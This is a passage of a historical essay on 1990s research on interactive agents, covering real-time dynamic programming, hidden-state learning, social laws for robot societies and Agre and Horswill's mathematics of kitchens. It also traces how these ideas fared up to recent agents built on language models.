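*Learning to Act Using Real-Time Dynamic Programming*, by Andrew Barto, Steven Bradtke and Satinder Singh, studies agents that improve as they act, whereas Beer's insects improved over generations. The problem has a set of states, a set of actions, a cost for each action, and known probabilities for the state that each action leads to. To reach a goal at the lowest expected cost, the agent needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each state.

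Dynamic programming, a method from the 1950s, finds a policy by estimating V(s), the expected cost of getting from state *s* to the goal. It improves each estimate using the estimates for the states that might come next:

V(s) ← min over a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

Here c(s, a) is the cost of action *a* in state *s*, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that it leads to state s′. The conventional method applies this update to every state and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

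The real-time version updates the estimate for the agent's current state, takes the action that came out best, and repeats this in the next state. After reaching the goal, the agent starts again. A good driver never enters most of the situations a car could get into, so estimating them precisely is wasted work. Helmert and Röger explain in their lecture slides, *Real-time Dynamic Programming*, that this method stores estimates only for relevant states, whereas the usual alternative keeps a table of all states and has to update each one repeatedly.

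The agent could settle for a mediocre route and never discover a better one. Barto, Bradtke and Singh avoid this by starting with estimates that are never higher than the true costs. An untried route then looks at least as good as it is, and the agent keeps trying such routes until their estimates rise. They proved that if every action has a positive cost and some policy is certain to reach the goal, the estimates converge, with probability one, to the correct values for every state that an optimal policy can reach from the start.

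They compared the methods on a race-track game. The state is a car's position and velocity on a grid. At each step the driver can change the horizontal and vertical velocity by one unit each, but one time in ten the command has no effect. A car that hits the edge goes back to the starting line. On the smaller of two tracks, a car could reach 9,115 states, of which only about 599 came up in optimal driving. The conventional method took 28 sweeps and 252,784 updates. Real-time dynamic programming averaged about 127,500 updates, and updated four-fifths of the states no more than ten times.

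The real-time method used about half as many updates, but the two methods stopped for different reasons. The conventional one ran until its estimates stopped changing, and the real-time one until lap times levelled off. The conventional method's estimates already gave an optimal policy after about 136,700 updates, although the method could not detect this. Judged by driving performance, the real-time method needed only about 7 per cent fewer updates. The stronger argument for it is that it can drive while it computes, and that in larger problems even one full sweep would take too much computation.

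Both methods need the probabilities in advance. A version that estimated them from experience needed about 218,500 updates. Q-learning, which learns the value of each action directly, without a model of the world, needed almost three million. Its updates take much less computation, since each involves a single action and a single outcome, but it also needed ten times as many practice runs, which would matter a great deal with a real car.

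### When the senses hide the state

All of this assumes that the agent can tell which state it is in. Steven Whitehead and Long-Ji Lin, in *Reinforcement Learning of Non-Markov Decision Processes*, examined what happens when it can't. For example, two junctions may look identical even though the agent should turn left at one and right at the other. A learner that goes by appearance has one estimate for both, which will be wrong for at least one. The error spreads because the update uses that estimate to judge every state leading to either junction. Whitehead had met the problem when he tried to teach a program with Pengi-style markers to stack blocks, because quite different piles could produce the same marker readings.

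In one group of remedies, the agent looks around until what it perceives identifies the state. Whitehead's Lion algorithm belongs to this group. McCallum describes it as giving any state with inconsistent rewards such a low value that the agent never goes there again. This works only if actions have predictable results and some path to the goal avoids all the ambiguous states. If every route passes through one of the twin junctions, the agent needs a memory, which Whitehead and Lin's other remedies provide. For example, the agent can add the last few observations to the present one, or train a network that takes its own earlier state as input. Memory makes these methods more general, but the agent then has to learn what to remember as well as what to do.

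Kenneth Basye, Thomas Dean and Kaelbling studied a related task, learning a map of an environment when the agent sometimes misperceives where it is or which move it has just made. They gave efficient algorithms that solve several versions of the task with high probability.

### Laws for robots

Other agents also cause trouble, because their actions change the results of one's own. In the early 1990s, researchers at Stanford planned to fill a new building with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No one programmer could foresee all the robots' encounters, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would get little else done. In *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) proposed fixing some rules beforehand, much as people agree to drive on the right. Each programmer follows the rules and can count on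 the others to do the same.

Their test case is a grid with *n* rows and *n* columns, on which *m* robots receive destinations at unpredictable times and travel to them. Two robots collide if they are on the same square at the same time. Each move takes one unit of time and one of energy, except that the first move after a stop takes *c* units of each, where *c* is more than 1.

The simplest law makes every robot keep moving along one fixed loop that snakes through the whole grid. The robots don't collide, even if they are blind, because they all advance together. But a robot may have to travel through the entire grid to reach a nearby square, which can take on the order of *n*² steps.

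A better law requires robots to sense others on neighbouring squares, and limits the number of robots to roughly the square root of *n*. It lays a network of one-way streets over the grid, 2*m* squares apart, with neighbouring streets running in opposite directions. The first robot to reach a junction goes first, and a robot may turn only a few times before it leaves the streets for the block that contains its destination. Inside the block it drives along the bottom row, waits long enough for the others to finish their trips, and then crosses to the opposite corner, passing through its destination. Every crossing takes the same number of moves, so a robot that entered earlier stays ahead.

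Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law prevents collisions, and that a trip that would take *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most *t* + 2*n* steps, plus a term that becomes negligible as the grid grows. On a grid of 100 by 100, a trip of 100 squares would take about 300 steps plus that extra term, compared with up to 10,000 under the snake. Long trips use hardly more energy than they would on an empty grid, since a waiting robot can switch off its motor. If restarting takes little energy, the designer can drop the wait, and the trip takes only about *c* times as long as it would alone. Shoham and Tennenholtz remark that robots able to accelerate with little energy might therefore be more useful than a sophisticated communication scheme.

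Shoham and Tennenholtz then generalized, defining a social law as a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action in every state where some condition holds. The designer marks certain states as "focal", meaning that agents may start from them or want to reach them. A law is useful if, for any two focal states, an agent has a legal policy that is certain to take it from the first to the second as long as the other agents obey the law. They call this policy a plan, though it is not a fixed sequence of actions. A law can fail to be useful because it is too lax to stop agents from obstructing each other, or because it is so strict that they can't reach their goals.

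Finding a useful law, or showing that none exists, is NP-complete in the number of states. Solutions to such problems can be checked quickly, but no known method finds them quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into the problem of finding a law. The puzzle is to choose which variables are true so that every clause in a list, such as "x or y or not-z", is true. The agent has to pass through a chain of states, one per clause, and has an action for each of x, not-x, y, not-y and so on. The action for x moves it past a clause containing x only if the law forbids the action for not-x. Choosing which actions to forbid therefore amounts to choosing which variables are true, so a useful law gives a solution to the puzzle.

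This difficulty is less of an obstacle because a designer needs to solve the problem only once, before the agents start. Shoham and Tennenholtz also found that the time needed grows only polynomially if an agent's state consists of a few separate components, such as location and arm position, and only a few laws affect each one.

The harder assumption to accept is that every agent will obey. They acknowledged this, asking how vulnerable such a society would be to "rogue agents". In the snake, a single stalled robot would cause a collision, because the blind robot behind would drive into it.

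### Whether agents need representations

The twin junctions show that an agent sometimes needs memory, but that memory doesn't have to be inside the agent. Kirsh's cooks, for example, used the counter as memory. Bruce Donald asks more generally how much internal memory, sensing, computation and communication a robot needs for a task, and when one of these, or a change the robot makes to its surroundings, can replace another.

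When an agent has internal state, the contributors disagree about whether to call it a representation. Beer explains the insect's walk by steady states and cycles, without asking what any neuron stands for. By Rosenschein and Kaelbling's definition, though, the same neurons carry information about the leg whenever their state narrows down where the leg could be. Both descriptions are true of the same network, so no experiment could decide between them, but they have different uses. A designer who wants a machine to track Fred's age has to begin with what its states should mean, while Beer didn't need to assign meanings because the genetic algorithm designed the network.

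Rosenschein and Kaelbling also differed from Brooks, who built robots from separate behaviours, each with its own sensing and acting. They granted that this discourages needless generality, but thought it produced very specific behaviours that don't recombine. They preferred one component that extracts widely useful information and another that acts on it. Kirsh (1991) went further in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*. He agreed with Brooks that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do.

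Two other papers in *Computational theories of interaction and agency* describe agents that seem to go beyond that limit. Barbara Hayes-Roth's architecture, which she illustrates with the monitoring of intensive-care patients, lets an agent change what it attends to and how it reasons as the demands on it change. Bonnie Webber and colleagues worked on animated human figures that follow instructions in English. Someone told to go into the kitchen and fetch the coffee urn expects the urn to be there even before seeing it or the kitchen.

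Such instructions pose a difficulty for the idea of knowledge without sentences. The register for Fred works because the designer knew about Fred in advance and gave him his own register. Rosenschein and Kaelbling noted that if the machine learned only at run time whom it was dealing with, the register's values would have to distinguish facts about Fred from facts about Sam. Each value would then combine a person with an age, which is close to a sentence.

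## What became of the program, 1996 to 2026

*Lifeworld Analysis*, which Agre and Horswill submitted to a journal in August 1996, is the most direct continuation of the program in Agre's introduction. It extends the mathematics of Horswill's paper in the collection to surroundings that the agent helps to maintain. Toast, a simulated cook with a dozen eggs, has a milder version of the problem that Fred and Sam pose for a register, because the eggs it has to track change with every order. Agre and Horswill showed how Toast could rely on the state of the kitchen instead of keeping its own records.

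### A mathematics of kitchens

In this mathematics, an environment is a pair (S, A), where S is the set of states the environment can be in and A is a set of actions, each of which turns one state into another. A policy gives an action for every state, whatever machinery carries it out. A goal is a subset of the states, and a policy solves the problem if following it eventually leads to a goal state.

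Many environments combine smaller ones. A car on a grid of streets has a row and a column, and can change only one of them at a time. Agre and Horswill call this a serial product:

E₁ ⇌ E₂ = (S₁ × S₂, {a₁ × i} ∪ {i × a₂})

S₁ × S₂ is the set of all pairs of states, and *i* is the action that changes nothing, so each action here affects only one component. In a parallel product, every action applies to both components at once.

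Acting on both parts at once can make a problem unsolvable. The paper's example is a flip-flop, which has two states, 0 and 1, and a single action that switches between them. Suppose you have two flip-flops, showing 0 and 1, and you want both to show 1. In the serial product, you flip the first and stop. In the parallel product, the only action flips both, so you alternate between (0, 1) and (1, 0) forever. Adding an action that leaves a flip-flop unchanged removes the difficulty, because you can then keep one at 1 while you flip the other. The difficulty never arises in a serial product, where solutions to the parts combine as long as the agent leaves a finished part alone while the other is unfinished.

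Agre and Horswill also needed to know when an agent can safely ignore most of its surroundings. A projection π turns each state of a detailed environment into a state of a simpler one, for instance by keeping the state of one egg and dropping the rest of the kitchen. It is a simple reduction if each action *a* in the simpler environment has a counterpart *a′* in the detailed one such that

π ∘ a′ = a ∘ π

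The circle means you do the operation on its right first. So acting in the full kitchen and then looking only at the egg must give the same result as looking only at the egg and then acting in the simpler world. The equation holds if cracking an egg leaves it cracked whatever else is in the kitchen, but not if the egg will crack only when there is a clean bowl. When it holds, you can translate any policy that solves the one-egg problem into one that solves the problem in the full kitchen.

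### Why every version of Toast worked

To find out what the many versions of Toast shared, Agre and Horswill began with a kitchen that contains one egg and no tools. Only one action ever advances the egg's preparation, so the policy is to take that action until the egg is done.

Then they added the tools. Because the agent can reset a tool without changing anything else, a cook who washes the whisk whenever it is dirty can treat the kitchen as one where whisks are always clean. Beating an egg takes one action in that simpler kitchen but may take two in the real one. The equation above doesn't allow for this, but Horswill had already defined a more general reduction that does.

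When there are several eggs, the agent has to choose which one to treat as "the egg", a choice Agre and Horswill call a binding. An agent that always takes the leftmost unfinished egg will finish them one after another, but one that chooses in no particular order might keep starting new eggs and never finish any. To make two dishes at once, the agent alternates between bindings. Agre and Horswill prove that this works if the dishes share no objects and the agent never neglects either dish permanently.

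The agent must also be able to find an egg it has already started, and the versions differ in how it does this. In the original Toast, any egg that is no longer whole is in use. In a later version, idle eggs are in the refrigerator and eggs in use are on the counter or in the pan, so any egg in front of the cook is one to work on. In both cases the binding is stored in the kitchen, so the program doesn't have to keep track of it. In the most extreme design, each egg has its own workspace, and the cook spins round between them and works on whichever egg it happens to face. Each version uses a different method to reduce the problem of a kitchen with many eggs to that of a kitchen with one.

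These conventions go beyond what Horswill had analysed in Polly because they depend on the agent's own actions. Unused eggs are in the refrigerator only because the cook leaves them there, whereas the carpet on the seventh floor was plain whatever the robot did.

The proofs assume that the agent can always do nothing, and Agre and Horswill acknowledge that this assumption is not trivial. For example, an egg keeps cooking while the cook butters the toast. Their theorem about alternating between dishes guarantees only that the cook will return to the pan after a finite time, and the egg may have burnt by then.

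### The part that stayed informal

The lifeworld never appears in the equations. Agre and Horswill took the term from the sociologists Alfred Schutz and Thomas Luckmann, and used it for an environment described through the customs, tools and regularities that give it meaning for some activity. A cat and its owner share a kitchen but have different lifeworlds. Agre and Horswill can prove mathematically that a simplification is safe, but they describe the customs that make it safe only in prose.

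Their best example is a hospital. Nobody can see whether an instrument is sterile, so hospitals rely on places and habits. A tongue depressor in its wrapper is clean and one in the bin is dirty. The staff disinfect surfaces at regular intervals whether or not anything has contaminated them, and they would still wash their hands if the hospital had no patients for a while. This way, nobody has to work out how dangerous each object is.

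Agre and Horswill thought that people do this constantly, often while doing something else. Someone who boils water in a whistling kettle, for example, gets both hot water and a signal to make the tea. They called this "cognitive autopoiesis", meaning that agents arrange their surroundings to support their own thinking, and doubted that any single theory would explain it. They also acknowledged a weakness in their approach. It assumes that people use things in customary ways, so it doesn't explain why a spoon handle works for prising open a lid. They did not claim that anyone could get through life without serious thinking, only that such thinking takes place against a background of reliable routine.

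### Agre's verdict

Agre assessed the program in *Toward a Critical Technical Practice*, a 1997 chapter in which he also looked back at Pengi. He wrote that research in the interactionist style had become reasonably well established as one approach within AI. Some people apparently saw AI's critics and dissidents, among them Beer, Clancey and Suchman, as a new establishment. Agre replied that they were an utterly disparate group and had never tried to form a school.

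Agre attributed part of Pengi's popularity to the American military, whose Strategic Computing Initiative was turning towards autonomous battlefield robots. ARPA, the military's research agency, and the AI community soon agreed, with little help from Agre or Chapman, that they needed "autonomous agents" and "reactive planning". A foundation devoted to military research had paid for Agre's first five years as a student, and ARPA later paid him too, including during months when he was reading a great deal of phenomenology and literary theory. He could not tell whether the laboratory's closeness to the military had made room for his work.

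If Agre was right about this, the program spread unevenly. Planning researchers took up uncertain and changing environments, which are much more like a battlefield or Pengi's maze than Agre's benign kitchen. The name "reactive planning" also made an alternative to planning sound like a kind of planning.

Agre gave four reasons why this keeps happening to alternatives in AI:

- Researchers can't easily see all the assumptions behind their own practice. RA, an earlier program of Agre's, improvised instead of following a plan, but its toy blocks had their names written on them, as if the program's symbols were part of the material world.
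- It is hard to turn a new intuition into a new technique.
- When someone does, colleagues can stretch words such as "planning" to cover it and call it nothing new.
- A new technique can't do much alone, so its inventor has to combine it with established ones, which pull it back towards the usual ways of building and describing programs.

Agre did not think the colleagues were simply wrong. He and Terry Winograd, another critic of AI, had each argued in print that the other's technical ideas were less new than they sounded, and Agre came to think both criticisms were right.

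This account could serve as an excuse, since it explains in advance why no program will ever persuade the sceptics. But Agre also proposed a way to make criticism useful. A critic who thinks an assumption is mistaken should predict what practical trouble it will cause, then check whether researchers run into it. If they do, the critic should help them understand it rather than declare that AI has failed. Agre called this combination of design and critique a critical technical practice. He thought he would probably no longer pursue it himself. He felt he had said everything he could through computer programs, and he had become a social scientist who studied the politics of networks and computing.

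Phoebe Sengers did take that path. In an essay in Electronic Book Review, she argues that the usual ways of building artificial characters make their behaviour fragmented and hard to understand. She proposes an architecture that organizes an agent's behaviour so that people can follow it as a story. She calls her approach "socially situated AI" and presents it as an example of critical technical practice, citing Agre's chapter. She draws on his way of criticizing AI, not on the mathematics of interaction. Experiments could show whether spectators find such agents easier to follow, but Sengers (1998) mentions in the acknowledgements to her thesis that a planned user study never took place.

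### Chapman and embodied cognition

Chapman, by contrast, wrote in a 2017 afterword on his website, Meaningness, that the movement "fizzled out" about five years after its high point in the mid-1980s. He blamed historical accidents, mainly in people's personal circumstances, and thought that others had since rediscovered many of its ideas without knowing their origin. The two verdicts are compatible, because Agre was describing a way of building programs and Chapman was describing a view of what people are.

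The afterword accompanies a paper that Chapman and Agre presented in 1986 on how abstract reasoning might grow out of everyday activity. They suggested that people learn to feed imagined inputs to the circuits that normally respond to the senses, and can then rehearse an action without carrying it out. A working version of this idea would have partly answered Vera and Simon's doubt about complex tasks. But they admitted that they didn't know how such learning happens in general, and they never finished the longer paper they promised.

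Chapman insisted that intellectual flaws did not end the movement, but his own history makes this doubtful. According to Nautilus' *The Limits of Formal Learning, or Why Robots Can't Dance* (2016), he had concluded at MIT that none of the approaches available then was likely to produce human-level AI. In 2022 he came across an old letter from Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher whose work had most influenced him and Agre. Dreyfus had kindly told them that practically everything in the 1986 paper was wrong, and Chapman now agrees.

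His complaint about rediscovery also needs qualifying. Embodied cognition is the view that thinking depends on the body and its dealings with the world as well as on the brain. In *An interview with David Chapman about the offloaded brain*, the programmer Brian Marick said that the books he had been reading about it cite Chapman and Agre and seem to treat them as pioneers. Chapman answered that the ideas were decades old, perhaps centuries, and that "what was novel was that we wrote code". So there is a direct link, but it is to Pengi and the other work of the 1980s rather than to the 1995 collection.

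Kirsh links the collection to distributed cognition, which studies thinking as something spread across people and their tools. *Distributed Cognition* (2000), which he wrote with James Hollan and Edwin Hutchins, proposed this approach as a foundation for research on how people use computers.

### Learning, hidden states and social laws

The second edition of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) devotes a section to real-time dynamic programming and repeats the race-track comparison. Helmert and Röger's slides for a university course on planning also cover the method, so it has found a place in the tradition that Agre was attacking.

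Kaelbling continued to work on agents that can't tell which state they are in. *Planning and Acting in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1998), which she wrote with Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra, describes an agent that keeps a probability for every state it might be in and revises these probabilities after each action and observation. The agent's policy gives an action for each set of probabilities. An agent at one of two identical junctions might look for a landmark before turning, because the information is worth the detour. Kaelbling is the link between this work and the collection, but the model came from operations research, where it was already decades old.

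In 1993 Littman classified environments by how much memory and foresight a learning agent needs to do as well as possible in them. Agre and Horswill cite this work as related to their own attempt to describe environments formally.

Shoham and Tennenholtz later asked whether a society of agents needs a lawgiver. In *On the Emergence of Social Conventions* (1997), agents meet in random pairs, and each switches to another action if that action has recently given it better results. A convention such as driving on the right can spread this way without a designer. Nobody has to solve the NP-complete problem of finding a law, but all the agents must still follow the same learning rule, so the question about rogue agents remains.

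Research on societies of agents still uses plans. In *Agency in the Age of AI*, Swarup (2025) calls the philosopher Michael Bratman's planning theory the most commonly accepted theory of agency in that field. Programmers apply it by giving an agent beliefs, desires and intentions, with the intentions as partial plans. Like directions from a friend, a partial plan leaves many decisions for later, so it is closer to what Agre and Chapman wanted than the complete list of steps they criticized.

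### Agents built on language models

Many recent agents are large language models, trained on huge amounts of text and connected to software that lets them take actions. In a Robohub discussion, one speaker called this almost entirely different from how multi-agent systems researchers had thought about agents. The speaker said those researchers worked with explicit models of the world, whereas the new systems are statistical and hard to inspect.

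Some of the old questions have nevertheless come back. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses whether researchers should study the model alone, the model together with the software around it, or the whole environment. In one of its examples, language models failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until the system included explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The ability belonged to the larger system, much as the stepping rhythm of Beer's insect belonged to the network and the leg together. But this resemblance does not come from the earlier work, since the textbook draws its comparison with human thinking from research on embodied and extended cognition, including that of the philosopher Alva Noë.

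The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes agent and environment as "intrinsically coupled" and criticizes other surveys for concentrating on the agent. Agre had made much the same complaint about AI in the 1980s. But the survey covers how researchers model, build and evaluate environments for agents, whereas Agre and Horswill wanted to explain how people's customs already make a kitchen easy to work in.

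Recent work that does look back at this period may cover only part of it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides agents into deliberative ones, which reason with internal representations, reactive ones, which follow rules and have no such representations, and hybrids. It names Brooks as a leading proponent of the reactive kind. Pengi has no obvious place in this scheme, because it represented the bees and blocks around it but made no plans.

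Swarup's paper cites later work by Beer, one of the collection's contributors, and Paul Williams for the idea that an agent's thinking can extend into its environment, which makes it hard to say where the agent ends. Swarup applies this idea to hostile environments. If people do some of their thinking with computers, an attacker can interfere with that thinking by hacking the computers, and generative AI makes such attacks easier. Agre and Horswill had mostly treated a cook's surroundings as a support, although they noted that conflict in shared and public places could disrupt that support. Swarup wants to study the danger by simulating people, AI tools and AI agents together in situations such as elections and epidemics, but the paper is a research proposal and reports no results.
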